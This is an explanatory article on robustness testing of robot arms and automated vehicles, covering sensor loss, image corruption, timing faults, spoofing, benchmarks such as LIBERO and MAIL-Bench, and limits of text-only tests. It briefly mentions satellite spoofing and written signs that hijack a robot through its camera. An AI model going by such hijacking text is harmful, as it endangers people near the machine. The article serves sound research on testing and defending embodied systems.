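# Robustness testing of robots and vehicles: sensor loss, image corruption, timing faults, physical change and spoofing

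## What does it mean to test the robustness of a robot or a vehicle?

Robustness testing of robots and automated vehicles measures how a machine's behaviour changes when a tester disturbs its sensor readings, the timing of its reactions, its hardware or its surroundings. These machines are embodied systems, meaning that their software turns sensor readings into physical movement. The program that does this, usually a trained neural network, is called the policy. A tester first runs the system undisturbed and measures the share of trials it completes, called the clean success rate. The tester then repeats the same task with one controlled change, called a perturbation. Many tests apply the change at several strengths, or severity levels, because a policy that tolerates a faint blur may fail under a strong one.

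### The loop of sensing, deciding and acting

Suppose a robot arm has to put a mug on a shelf. One camera views the table from the side and another sits on the wrist. Sensors in the joints report each joint's angle and whether the gripper is open. Roboticists call these readings proprioception. From the images and readings, the policy computes a small movement, and the motors carry it out. The hand has now moved and may have nudged the mug, so the next images differ from the last ones. The cycle repeats many times a second until the mug is on the shelf.

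An automated car following a van runs the same cycle with more kinds of sensor. Cameras supply colour and detail, such as brake lights and lane markings. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to measure distances. Radar does something similar with radio waves and also measures how fast an object is approaching. A satellite positioning receiver works out the car's location from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The software then sets the steering, throttle and brakes, the car moves, and the sensors take new readings.

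The survey *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides such a machine into three layers, which handle perception, decisions, and the planning and control of movement. It adds the physical environment as a fourth part. Including the environment matters for testing because each action changes it, which affects what the machine observes next.

### VLA models and driving stacks

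Many recent robot arms run on a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a single network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, write such a policy as a probability distribution:

π(a<sub>t:t+H</sub> | o<sub>t</sub>, ℓ)

Here o<sub>t</sub> is the observation at time t, made up of one or more images and the robot's joint positions, and ℓ is the instruction, for example "put away the dishes". The output a<sub>t:t+H</sub> is an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the policy predicts in one computation. The policy learns mostly by imitation. People steer the robot through a task, and training adjusts the network to make their recorded actions likely, given the recorded images, joint positions and instruction. The policy therefore learns from one set of cameras, in certain positions and lighting,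 and a perturbation moves it away from those conditions.

Each action is only a few numbers. OpenVLA, an open VLA model with seven billion parameters, outputs seven per time step: three for the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the gripper. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) reports that OpenVLA takes 0.33 seconds to produce one action on an A100 graphics processor, which is too slow for a robot that needs 25 or more commands a second. Chunks reduce this problem if the network can compute the whole sequence of actions at once. Kim and colleagues used chunks of eight steps in simulation and 25 steps on a real two-armed robot, which ran at 25 steps a second. The robot carried out each chunk in full before the policy computed the next, so new images could not influence its movement for about a second at a time.

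Some of these robots have little else between the network and the motors. The π0.5 model sends target positions for the arms, gripper and torso 50 times a second, and simple controllers drive the joints toward them. The system has no separate trajectory planner and no collision detection, so if a bad image leads to a bad target, the arm moves toward it.

Automated cars have more often used a stack of separate components. Perception turns raw sensor data into a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Localization works out where the car is, typically by combining satellite positioning, wheel rotation and a match between sensor data and a stored map. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands. An engineer can log what passes between the components and find where a fault first caused an error, which is much harder inside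 a single network. But Ma and colleagues argue that components rarely pass on how uncertain their results are, so a planner may receive a pedestrian's position with no indication that it came from an impaired camera. Some driving systems now use one network from camera to steering, and some robots keep a separate planner.

Three VLA models recur in the robustness literature:

- OpenVLA-OFT is Kim and colleagues' retrained version of OpenVLA, which computes a whole action chunk in one pass.
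- π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, first predicts a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then the actions for it. *HWAM* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, describes its successor π0.7.
- GR00T is NVIDIA's open series for humanoid robots. As NVIDIA (2025), in *GR00T N1*, describes the first release, a vision-language module interprets the scene ten times a second while a faster module generates chunks of 16 actions. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5* (2025) came out three months later, and NVIDIA (2026) released N1.7 in early access in April 2026.

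### Closed-loop and open-loop tests

Testers can score a policy with an open-loop or a closed-loop test. An open-loop test replays recorded data and compares the policy's output for each frame with what the human driver or operator did at that moment. The policy's output doesn't affect the next frame, which comes from the recording. In a closed-loop test, in a simulator or on a real machine, each action changes what the system senses next.

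A small calculation shows why the two can disagree. Suppose a robot hand is moving toward a mug and every action is off by 1 millimetre, always to the left. An open-loop test over 20 recorded frames finds 20 errors of 1 millimetre and reports an average of 1 millimetre. In a closed loop the outcome depends on what the policy does about an offset that already exists. Let r be the fraction of the old offset that remains after the next action, so that

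new offset = r × old offset + 1 mm

| Response to an existing offset | r | Offset after 10 steps | Offset after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects half of it each step | 0.5 | 2 mm | 2 mm |
| Leaves it alone | 1.0 | 10 mm | 20 mm |
| Makes it worse | 1.2 | 26 mm | 187 mm |

The open-loop score is the same in every row, but in the closed loop one hand grasps the mug, another probably misses it, and the last is almost 19 centimetres away. Real systems are not this linear, but a value of r above 1 is quite possible for a policy trained by imitation. Once the hand has left the path that people demonstrated, the images no longer resemble the training images, and the next action may be worse than the one before. Ma and colleagues list this kind of error growth among their four main explanations for failures of embodied systems, and note that it can occur without any single component failing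 outright.

A perturbation can act on either term of the equation. Image noise may raise the error of each action from 1 millimetre to 3, which an open-loop test would detect. A fault that weakens the correction but leaves the single action almost unchanged would barely affect an open-loop score, yet it could still cause the task to fail.

Two recordings that Kim and colleagues made on their two-armed robot show whether a policy uses feedback. In one, a model called RDT-1B missed the bowl it was supposed to fill and kept pouring into empty space. In the other, π0, the predecessor of π0.5, failed to grasp a green pepper and tried again. Kim and colleagues suspect that RDT-1B relied too heavily on proprioception and too little on its cameras. The recordings are chosen examples, so they don't measure how common either behaviour is.

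When a policy outputs actions in chunks of eight, the hand in the example drifts 8 millimetres before a new image can lead to a correction. But the policy also makes fewer separate decisions, and each one keeps several movements consistent with one another. Kim and colleagues think chunking therefore reduces the build-up of errors, but they infer this from better results on long tasks and did not measure the build-up itself.

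### Five families of perturbation

Researchers classify the faults that can affect a robot in different ways. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates faults with an outside origin, such as weather or an attacker, from faults inside the machine, such as a worn part or a software error. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 22 perturbations by what they act on: vision (ten), the written instruction (four), proprioception (three), the actions (three) and the environment (two). Grouping faults by what has happened to the information or the hardware is more useful for following a fault from cause to effect, and it gives five families.

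- Sensor loss: a sensor stops delivering usable data, as when a camera cable works loose and the picture goes black.
- Image corruption: a frame still arrives, but noise, blur, glare, darkness or weather has degraded it. Low evening sun on a dirty windscreen is a familiar case.
- Physical shift: the hardware or the surroundings differ from those in training. Someone wiping down a workbench knocks the camera bracket, and from then on the camera points a few degrees lower.
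- Timing: observations or actions come late, as in a video call with lag. The hand closes where the cup was a moment ago.
- Spoofing: someone deliberately feeds a sensor false signals. A transmitter near an airfield imitates positioning satellites, and a drone computes a position several streets from its real one.

Some of these categories are easy to confuse. A camera that keeps sending an old frame has a timing fault, which a test of image quality would miss because the picture is still sharp. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a benchmark for visual faults, therefore groups stale camera frames separately from degraded images. Drowning out satellite signals with radio noise is an attack, but it causes sensor loss rather than spoofing because the receiver has no position left to report. A spoofed receiver reports a position that looks normal but is false. Xing and colleagues also distinguish spoofing,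 which manipulates the physical signal or the surroundings, from attacks that alter a model's digital input.

One benchmark often spans several of the five families. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies the layout of objects, the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the light, the background textures and the noise in the image. Most of these are physical shift or image corruption, but rewording the instruction falls outside the five families because it leaves the sensors, timing and hardware unchanged. A further experiment replaces camera images with black frames, which is sensor loss. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) keeps every task the same and changes only the robot's own set-up, including camera position, camera calibration and signal timing.

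### LIBERO, the shared test bench

These benchmarks are named after *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm to which later researchers added perturbations. Liu and colleagues originally designed the tasks to study lifelong learning, or whether a robot that learns one task after another can reuse old skills without losing them. They used "robustness" to mean robustness to the order in which the tasks came.

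The arm is a simulated Franka Emika Panda, a common laboratory model. According to *Generative Visual Foresight Meets Task-Agnostic Pose Estimation in Robotic Table-Top Manipulation* (2025), its training data contain proprioception and small colour images from two cameras, one at the side and one on the hand. People steered the simulated arm by hand to record 50 demonstrations of each task.

Robustness studies mostly use 40 of the tasks, in four suites of ten. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always has to put a bowl on a plate, but there are two identical bowls and it can identify the right one only by its location. LIBERO-Object varies the item the robot has to pick up. LIBERO-Goal keeps the same objects in the same places and varies what the robot has to do with them; *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) lists instructions such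 as "turn on the stove" and "put the wine bottle on the rack". LIBERO-Long has tasks with several stages.

The simulator ends a run and counts it as a success once every logical condition in the goal holds, for instance that a drawer is open or that one object is on another. This makes LIBERO easy to run and repeat, and Chen and colleagues can run the same task from the same random starting point with and without a perturbation. Developers also usually train their policies on demonstrations of the test tasks, so an unfamiliar task is unlikely to explain a low score under perturbation. But the simulator checks only the conditions in the goal, so a run can still count as a success if the arm knocks over a bottle on its way to the stove.

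### Three outcomes that a test can record

The simplest outcome to measure is how much of its performance the system keeps. If a policy completes 90 of 100 clean trials and 45 of the same 100 trials with a blurred camera, its retention is 45/90, or 50 percent. Chen and colleagues report a similar ratio, dividing the success rate over all perturbed runs by the success rate over the matching clean runs.

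A test can also record whether the system detected the fault and whether it reached a safe state. In degradation detection, the system detects that its own sensing has become unreliable, and it might then warn the operator or send a message that switches the planner to another sensor. A safe fallback is a change to slower, limited or stopped operation that keeps risk low after a fault. For automated cars, the stable stopped state at the end of the fallback is called a minimal risk condition.

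A system can achieve one of these outcomes without the others. For example, four cars might respond differently when the sun blinds their front cameras. The first completes its trip without detecting the fault. The second raises a warning but keeps its speed and hits a barrier. The third has no warning system and hits the same barrier. The fourth detects the fault, slows down and stops on the hard shoulder. A score based on completed trips ranks the first car highest and gives the fourth the same zero as the two that crashed. LIBERO's success check likewise gives the same failing result to an arm that halts when its camera goes dark and an arm that sweeps the dishes off the table.

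Recording the other two outcomes requires extra equipment as well as extra scoring. A VLA model outputs an action chunk, and π0.5 also outputs the name of a subtask, but neither output contains information about the condition of a camera. The network still computes a next movement when it receives a black frame. The tester can record a detection only if the developers add a monitor that checks the sensors or the policy's behaviour.

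## What do tests confined to text miss?

A text test gives a model written prompts and grades its written answers. The tester might describe a kitchen and ask for a plan to clear the table, or ask for something dangerous and check whether the model refuses. No robot moves, so nobody has to reset the table or repair a gripper, and the tester can give the same thousand prompts to every new version of the model.

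### The case for text tests

Some dangerous failures appear in text before the robot moves. Ma and colleagues describe robots run by language models whose plans made sense as language but sent the machine into a restricted zone or switched on tools in an unsafe order. If the model writes its plan down, a reader can catch either mistake. A text test can also catch a model that agrees to a harmful request. A closed-loop test may miss this because it usually measures whether the robot completes its task, so a robot told to pour bleach into a kettle would pass by doing it.

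Text is also a good way to test knowledge of rules. *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (2025) draws written questions from the driving manuals of US states and adds pictures of signs and junctions. Models often make mistakes about right of way. Such mistakes at a junction would make a car dangerous even if its cameras worked perfectly.

Some evidence suggests that question-and-answer scores predict how well robots perform. In *RoboBench*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked 18 models 6,092 questions about robot tasks, with images or video frames. They then gave several open models a little extra training to turn them into robot policies and ran them in simulation. Models that scored well on questions about objects tended to succeed more often on CALVIN, a benchmark of tabletop tasks, with a correlation of 0.884 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation). On ten long LIBERO tasks, success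 had a correlation of 0.677 with scores on questions about where to touch an object and how to move it. These correlations come from only a handful of models, and may simply reflect that generally better models do better at everything. The questions also included pictures, so the results support question-and-answer testing more than text-only testing.

### The movement and its timing

OpenVLA outputs seven numbers at each step, so a test confined to text has nothing to grade. π0.5 names its next subtask in words, but "pick up the plate" is still the right subtask if the hand closes three centimetres to the left of the plate, so grading the text would miss the error. Ma and colleagues argue that reasoning in language leaves out forces, friction, timing and uncertainty, which largely decide whether a movement is safe.

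A robot can keep moving after it is told to stop, even when its policy has been trained on that command. *DERAIL* (2026), a study of instructions that change while a robot is moving, reports an experiment with OpenVLA-OFT. The researchers first trained the policy on 100 short recordings that paired "remain still" with zero commanded hand movement, mixed with 50 ordinary demonstrations. They then had it start each of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks and switched the instruction to "remain still" at one of five moments, for 50 runs in total. Over the next 100 steps, about five seconds, the hand travelled 41 centimetres on average. In every run it ended at least 10 centimetres from where it had been at the switch.

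The training recordings lasted only 20 steps, so a lack of longer examples might explain some of the drift. But the hand moved almost 8 centimetres on average in the first 20 steps alone. A written test could check whether a model can explain "remain still", but it could not measure this movement.

When an instruction arrives also matters. When the researchers switched π0.5 from one LIBERO-Goal task to another after 10 steps, it completed the new task in 90.0 percent of 90 runs. When they switched after 25 steps, the rate was 34.4 percent. The pairs of instructions were the same, so only the arm's progress through the first task differed. The researchers discarded any actions left over from the old chunk at the switch, so those actions do not explain the drop. A test confined to text would miss this effect because it has no equivalent of switching tasks at step 10 or step 25 of an arm's movement.

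### Does the instruction steer the robot?

A robot can do what it was told without using the instruction. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with meaningless strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd". The arm made nearly the same movement as before and grasped the salad dressing. When they kept the original instruction but removed the bottle, the gripper closed on the air where the bottle usually stood. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup.

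These are individual observations and give no failure rate. Zhou and colleagues also measured success rates for OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, running 50 trials per task. The models scored above 90 percent on standard LIBERO and close to zero when the objects were moved or the task changed slightly. The main exception was π0.5, which completed 38 percent of LIBERO-Goal trials with moved objects, while the other two completed none.

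Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policies replay memorized movements. The results with moved objects fit that conclusion well. The result with a meaningless instruction has a milder explanation, because the scene in many LIBERO tasks suggests what to do, and the policy may never have needed the words. Zhou and colleagues also report that small rewordings can hurt performance badly, which is hard to explain if the policies ignore language altogether.

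*DERAIL* separates these possibilities by changing one input at a time. The researchers replaced every camera image with a uniform colour, replaced every instruction with "remain still", or froze proprioception at its first reading. Each policy ran 2,000 trials per condition across the four main LIBERO suites. Two of the five policies, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA, belong to a related type called world-action models.

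| Policy | Undisturbed | Uniform image | "Remain still" | Frozen proprioception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 0.0% | 60.3% | 41.7% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 1.7% | 19.3% | 7.9% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 1.9% | 55.6% | no separate input |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6% | 0.0% | 46.0% | 86.6% |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 0.1% | 58.7% | no separate input |

In the "remain still" column, the simulator still checked for the original task, so each success means the robot completed that task after being told to do nothing. An obedient robot would have scored zero, but a low score doesn't prove obedience, since some arms picked up the wrong object. On LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene, success fell to between 1.6 and 12.8 percent, so these policies do depend on language when the scene alone doesn't determine the task.

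The models almost always failed without usable images. The few successes of π0 and π0.5 were mostly accidents, in which the hand drifted toward the stove and happened to turn the knob. This test differs from removing a camera during a task, because the model received a uniform image from the first step, and such an image is unlike anything in the training data. The effect of frozen proprioception varied widely. With frozen readings, OpenVLA-OFT completed 93.4 percent of trials on LIBERO-Long but only 7.2 percent on LIBERO-Spatial.

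The researchers took the undisturbed scores from earlier publications and released models and did not rerun those tests. This hardly matters for a fall from 97 percent to zero, but it might matter for Fast-WAM's fall from 97.6 to 86.6 percent.

In a further experiment, the researchers changed OpenVLA-OFT's instruction to "remain still" while it was reaching for a bowl. It lifted the bowl in all 20 runs. When they masked everything in the images except the robot and the bowl, it still lifted the bowl in 17 of 20 runs. Seeing the robot's hand near the bowl was apparently enough to make it continue the grasp.

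Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, set the picture directly against the words. They trained a small policy, built on the one-billion-parameter model InternVL3-1B, on short movements such as lowering an object or carrying it to the left. Then they held the instruction and the robot's state fixed, changed only the image, and recorded how often the predicted movement ended on the instructed side. Choosing a direction at random would give 50 percent. Over 100 cases per condition, the policy went the right way:

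- in 98 percent of cases with the image that belonged to the instruction
- in 63 percent with no image
- in 66 percent with another image of the same scene
- in 35 percent with an image from a recording of the opposite movement.

When the picture conflicted with the instruction, the policy moved against the instruction about two times in three. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which one demonstration may contain hundreds of images but only one instruction. The images and instructions also agree, so training does not penalize a policy that works out the direction from the picture alone. This was one small policy trained on artificially short movements, and Lin and colleagues use the result to motivate their own training method, so the exact percentages are not a reliable guide to larger models. But the dependence on images matches what *DERAIL* found in five other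 policies.

A model could pass any written quiz about "up" and "down" and still fail this test. The failure lies in how the policy combines words and images into a movement, while a written quiz checks only whether the model connects words with other words.

### Plausible answers without a picture

A model given images with its questions may still answer without using them. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested this with DriveBench, a benchmark for vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words. They asked 12 models about road scenes with the original images, with 15 kinds of image corruption, from fog to video compression, and with no visual information.

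One set of multiple-choice questions asked what another road user was doing, for example going ahead or turning left. GPT-4o answered 59.0 percent correctly with the images and 59.5 percent without them. Of the six other models tested, three changed by no more than 2.5 points and three fell by 20 to 37 points. Models can therefore often give plausible answers without any visual evidence, though not every model does. Human participants scored 93.3 percent on clear images and did much worse on corrupted ones, while most models' scores barely changed. The human comparison used only 15 of the 200 scenes. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

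The questions contain clues because they give the camera and the object's coordinates. A car in the middle of the front view, for example, is probably going straight on. LLaVA-1.5, one of the models that scored just as well without images, answered "going ahead" every time. Such guessing works better when the data are skewed. Xie and colleagues also examined DriveLM, the older dataset from which they took their scenes, where "going ahead" dominates the answers. A model trained on it scored over 90 percent on these questions with no visual information. The researchers balanced the answers better for DriveBench, but several models still scored just as well without the images.

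Accuracy scoring can also reward a driving system for guessing well when it would be safer and more useful for it to report that it can't see. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the corruption in the question, some models replied that the image did not allow a conclusion, and their scores fell, by almost 20 points for LLaVA-NeXT. The models rarely raised the problem unless the question mentioned it, so a test that never asks about image quality would give little evidence of whether they can detect degraded images.

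Luo and colleagues ran a similar check on their own benchmark by giving GPT-5.4 the questions without images. Its score fell from 56.2 to 27.1 points on perception and from 46.4 to 25.6 on questions about where and how to act on an object. Both of the lower scores are close to guessing, so those questions do test vision. On long-horizon planning, however, the model scored 70.9 points with images and 73.7 without.

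The scoring probably explains part of this. The model writes a list of steps, and a second model compares them with a reference plan and judges whether they would achieve milestones such as an open drawer. No robot carries out the steps, so a grasp that misses by three centimetres can't lower the score. Human participants scored only 54.5, which suggests that the score also rewards plans written in the expected form. Images did help when the instruction was indirect, such as "I'm thirsty" instead of a request for a drink. GPT-5.4 scored 50.8 on indirect instructions with images and 38.5 without. Images made almost no difference on explicit instructions.

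Physical errors are hard to diagnose by question and answer, even with pictures. Luo and colleagues asked models and humans what had gone wrong in real robot runs, where typical errors include a gripper in the right place at the wrong angle. The best model scored 43.7 percent and the humans 47.3 percent. Both scored about 81 percent on faulty plans, but the researchers had created those plans by altering correct ones, which may have made the mistakes easier to spot.

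### Which test can detect which failure?

These results don't justify dropping text tests. The LIBERO experiments included no harmful instructions, so they don't show whether written prompts can expose a model that would accept such instructions. They also reveal a weakness in closed-loop tests, since a policy can score above 90 percent on LIBERO without needing its instruction in many tasks. However, a good written answer doesn't establish that a robot will move safely. That inference is weakest for a VLA model that outputs only actions, because a written test can examine at most the language model on which the developers built the policy. If a language model writes plans for a separate controller, a text test examines the language model but leaves the controller untested.

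Tests with images need a control that runs the same questions without the pictures, which takes little work. If the score stays the same, the questions don't test whether the model uses the images. Tests that use only typed prompts also miss instructions that reach a robot through its camera, such as written signs that hijack it.

| Failure | Written prompts only | Questions with images | Closed-loop test |
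|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to a harmful instruction | Yes | Yes | Only if the tester includes one and scores refusal |
| States an unsafe plan | Yes, if the prompt describes the hazard | Yes, if the hazard is visible | Only if the system records its plan |
| Answers or acts without using the image | No | Yes, with a no-image control | Yes, if the tester replaces the images |
| Moves against its instruction | No | No | Yes, if the scene allows several tasks |
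| Keeps moving after a stop command | No | No | Yes, if the tester measures movement |
| Reacts too late | No | No | Yes, if the test includes real delays |

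## What happens when a sensor stops working?

When a camera fails during a task, the policy may receive no images, or images that no longer match the scene. Five cases are worth separating because a policy may respond differently to each.

| Fault | What the policy receives | Why the response may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Absent stream | No frame, and a flag that marks the camera as missing | The policy can leave the camera out, if its training covered this case |
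| Black frame | A valid image without a scene in it | The network processes the darkness like any other picture |
| Frozen frame | A sharp image of one past moment | The scene seems to stand still while proprioception reports movement |
| Stale delivery | A moving picture that lags behind | Every position is slightly out of date |
| Intermittent dropout | Normal frames with gaps | The effect depends on whether a gap coincides with a reading |

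An absent stream and a black frame differ in how the network weighs its inputs. A VLA model cuts each image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. An operation called attention then combines the tokens. In Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act Under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, a missing camera drops out of this operation, which amounts to giving token j the weight

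w<sub>j</sub> = m<sub>j</sub> exp(s<sub>j</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> m<sub>k</sub> exp(s<sub>k</sub>)

Here s<sub>j</sub> is the token's relevance score, and m<sub>j</sub> is 1 if its camera works and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a wrist camera and a side camera supply one token each, with equal scores, so each token has a weight of one half. If the wrist camera is absent and the software sets its m to 0, the side camera's token gets the full weight. If the wrist camera sends a black frame, its m remains 1 and its token can keep a large share of the weight.

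Frozen and stale frames both show the past, but only a frozen frame gets further out of date. If a hand moves at 10 centimetres a second, a picture that is always 0.2 seconds late shows it 2 centimetres behind, while a frozen picture is 30 centimetres out after three seconds. The effect of intermittent dropout depends largely on when it occurs. A policy that runs at 20 steps a second and computes new actions every eight steps reads its cameras every 0.4 seconds. A gap of 0.2 seconds may fall between two readings and change nothing, or it may cover a reading, so that the policy computes the next 0.4 seconds of actions without that camera.

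### Removing a camera partway through a task

Jiang and colleagues built MAIL-Bench to measure the effect of losing a camera during a task. Its software can also produce black, frozen, stale and intermittent frames, but the official score covers only missing camera streams, and the paper reports no results for the other faults.

The benchmark uses 18 tasks in simulated kitchens, such as closing a fridge, turning on a tap or moving an object from the counter to a cabinet. The policies had already learned these tasks. Each task has 50 fixed scenes, which makes 900 in total. The robot has a wrist camera and two third-person cameras on its base that view the arm and the workspace. For each scene, the test proceeds as follows:

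1. The policy attempts the task with all cameras. If it fails, the scene plays no part in the camera-loss tests.
2. If it succeeds, the benchmark records how many steps it took.
3. The simulator returns to the same starting state with the same random seed, and the policy begins again.
4. After 30, 45 or 60 percent of the recorded number of steps, the benchmark removes the wrist camera, both third-person cameras or all three. They stay off until the end.

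A run that took 400 steps would therefore lose its camera at step 120, 180 or 240. Tying the cutoff to the policy's pace matters because at step 120 a fast policy may already hold the object while a slow one is still reaching for it. When the camera cuts out, the benchmark also discards any remaining actions from the current chunk and asks for new ones, so the policy can't keep following a plan it made with full vision.

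Three choices of camera and three moments give nine fault conditions. For task j, let H<sub>j</sub> be the share of the 50 scenes that the policy solves with all cameras. Let M<sub>c,j</sub> be the share of those solved scenes that it still solves under fault c. M is retention, computed on the same paired scenes. The score for one task is

S<sub>j</sub> = (H<sub>j</sub> + M<sub>1,j</sub> + … + M<sub>9,j</sub>) / 10

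and the final score is the average over the 18 tasks. GR00T N1.5 on the five pick-and-place tasks shows how this works:

| Condition | Cut at 30% | Cut at 45% | Cut at 60% | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist camera missing | 0.163 | 0.276 | 0.341 | 0.780 |
| Third-person cameras missing | 0.165 | 0.224 | 0.424 | 0.813 |
| All cameras missing | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The nine values add up to 1.603. Adding the clean success rate of 0.732 gives 2.335, and dividing by ten gives 0.234 after rounding. The clean success rate accounts for almost a third of this score. The average retention over the nine faults is only 0.178, which is a better measure of the effect of a broken camera.

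Another problem is that the final average weights every task equally, even when a task's score is based on only a few scenes. π0.5 closed the toaster oven door in only 2 of 50 scenes, yet it scored 0.554 on that task because it often solved the same two scenes without a camera. It moved an object from the sink to the counter in 45 scenes and scored 0.277.

The benchmark also signals a missing camera to the policy immediately, so it doesn't test whether the policy can detect sensor degradation. Like LIBERO, it gives no credit for a safe stop. Retention doesn't measure whether continuing is safer than stopping.

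### Wrist camera or third-person cameras?

Both models lost more performance when the wrist camera failed than when both third-person cameras failed. The table shows retention on the paired scenes, averaged over the 18 tasks.

| Model | Missing view | Cut at 30% | Cut at 45% | Cut at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Wrist | 16.5% | 21.9% | 30.7% |
| π0.5 | Third-person | 34.0% | 36.5% | 47.6% |
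| π0.5 | All | 3.8% | 8.6% | 17.6% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Wrist | 16.5% | 26.7% | 37.7% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Third-person | 24.7% | 28.5% | 40.7% |
| GR00T N1.5 | All | 4.8% | 8.9% | 12.4% |

The gap is wide for π0.5 and fairly narrow for GR00T N1.5. π0.5 never solved three of the tasks even with working cameras, and these count as zero in its averages, so its retention on the other 15 is about a fifth higher than the table shows. This affects comparisons between the models but not between cameras.

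The averages hide large differences between tasks. With all cameras, π0.5 turned on the tap in 30 scenes. It still solved all 30 when it lost both third-person cameras at the 30 percent mark, but none when it lost the wrist camera at the same point. Closing the fridge depended more on the third-person cameras. Of the 23 scenes it solved with all cameras, π0.5 still solved 70 percent without the wrist camera and 9 percent without the third-person cameras. GR00T N1.5 showed the same pattern on both tasks, though less extreme. The wrist camera probably gives the best view of the fingers lining up with the small tap handle, while much of the larger fridge door may lie outside its view.

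Later losses usually did less damage, presumably because less of the task remained. Some tasks could even be finished without any vision. When GR00T N1.5 lost every camera 30 percent of the way through sliding a dishwasher rack, it still finished in a third of the scenes it could otherwise solve. When it lost them at 60 percent, it finished in over half. Once the robot's hand is moving the rack, proprioception and the instruction may be enough to complete the task. On pick-and-place, the model almost never succeeded without any camera.

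### MINT and training with missing cameras

Jiang and colleagues also propose a two-part remedy called MINT. The first part is to continue training the policy with some cameras missing. All cameras work in 60 percent of the training episodes. The wrist camera is missing in 17 percent, the third-person cameras in another 17 percent, and all cameras in the remaining 6 percent. Most of these losses last until the end of the episode, and the rest are short gaps.

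The second part predicts the missing images while the robot works. If the wrist camera or all cameras are missing, MINT uses the last two frames to estimate how each part of the image was moving, then shifts the last frame to match. If third-person cameras are missing, it uses a world model, a network that generates the next images from earlier images and the robot's commanded actions.

Predicted images can drift from reality, so MINT also uses the world model to predict the view of the wrist camera, which still works, and compares this prediction with the real image. If the two differ too much, MINT stops using the predicted third-person views for the rest of the episode. It stops using them after 64 steps (about three seconds) in any case. The policy then continues with the third-person cameras marked as missing.

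MINT raised the overall score of GR00T N1.5 from 0.246 to 0.462 and that of π0.5 from 0.257 to 0.349. But MINT also involves 30,000 more training steps, which could help a policy even if no camera was ever missing during them. For GR00T N1.5, Jiang and colleagues ran controls that help to separate the causes:

| Version of GR00T N1.5 | Clean success | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.450 | 0.246 |
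| Extra training with all cameras, plus prediction | 0.532 | 0.351 |
| Extra training with missing cameras, no prediction | 0.540 | 0.438 |
| MINT (missing cameras and prediction) | 0.544 | 0.462 |

Almost half of the total gain occurred without any missing-camera training. Adding that training raised the score by another 0.111, while adding prediction to a policy already trained with missing cameras raised it by only 0.024. Most of the rise in clean success also appeared in the version trained with all cameras, so missing-camera training is not the main reason for it. π0.5 had no such control, so some of its gain may also come from extra training.

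Prediction helped most when the third-person cameras failed early, raising retention from 40.5 to 50.4 percent. In several other conditions it made no difference or lowered retention slightly. The world model needs 9.2 gibibytes of additional graphics memory, and each prediction takes about 40 times as much computation as one query to GR00T N1.5.

MINT did not help π0.5 when the wrist camera failed at 30 percent. Retention went from 16.5 to 15.6 percent, and the 95 percent interval for the change runs from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 4.4. At 45 percent the interval also includes zero. On the tasks with fixtures and navigation, retention was lower with MINT than without it in five of the nine conditions, mostly by small amounts. Each version's retention covers only the scenes that it solved itself, and π0.5 solved 417 scenes with MINT and 362 without it, so these comparisons don't cover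 exactly the same scenes. If the added scenes are harder, retention understates MINT's benefit.

Jiang and colleagues then tried MINT on a real AgiBot G2 robot. The robot put a cube in a drawer, a cube in a bowl and a cup on a plate, and stacked cups, with ten trials for each task and condition. MINT did better than GR00T N1.5 in every setting with missing cameras and no worse when all cameras worked. The trials are useful evidence that the method runs in real time outside a simulator, but ten are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If a robot succeeds in 7 of 10 trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate is roughly 40 to 89 percent.

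Hiding cameras during training may help even when no camera fails. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bimanual Vision-Language-Action Models via Embarrassingly Simple Modality Masking*, trained a policy for two-armed robots while randomly hiding the instruction, both wrist cameras together, and some of the internal slots from which the network computes its actions. They never hid the main camera, which views the whole workspace. On ten simulated tasks, average success rose from 41.0 to 62.7 percent. In scenes with new backgrounds, lighting and distracting objects, the success rate rose by 11.4 points from 3.7 percent.

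Cheng and colleagues think that a policy that always sees every view learns accidental links between them, such as one involving a bright object that happens to be in the idle arm's view. Hiding the wrist cameras breaks these links. But when they hid the main camera in training, success in one comparison was 37.0 percent, against 64.0 percent with their usual method, because the wrist cameras often couldn't see where the object had to go. The gains in new scenes concern distraction and changed appearance, so they don't show how well the policy copes with a dead camera.

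### Does a robot need to feel its own position?

Experiments on proprioception seem to contradict each other. *LIBERO-RIG* added random noise of up to 5 centimetres and 8 degrees to the hand position and orientation that the policy received. The joint controller still read the true values. At the middle of five severity levels, eight models averaged 93.1 percent success, compared with 93.2 percent without noise.

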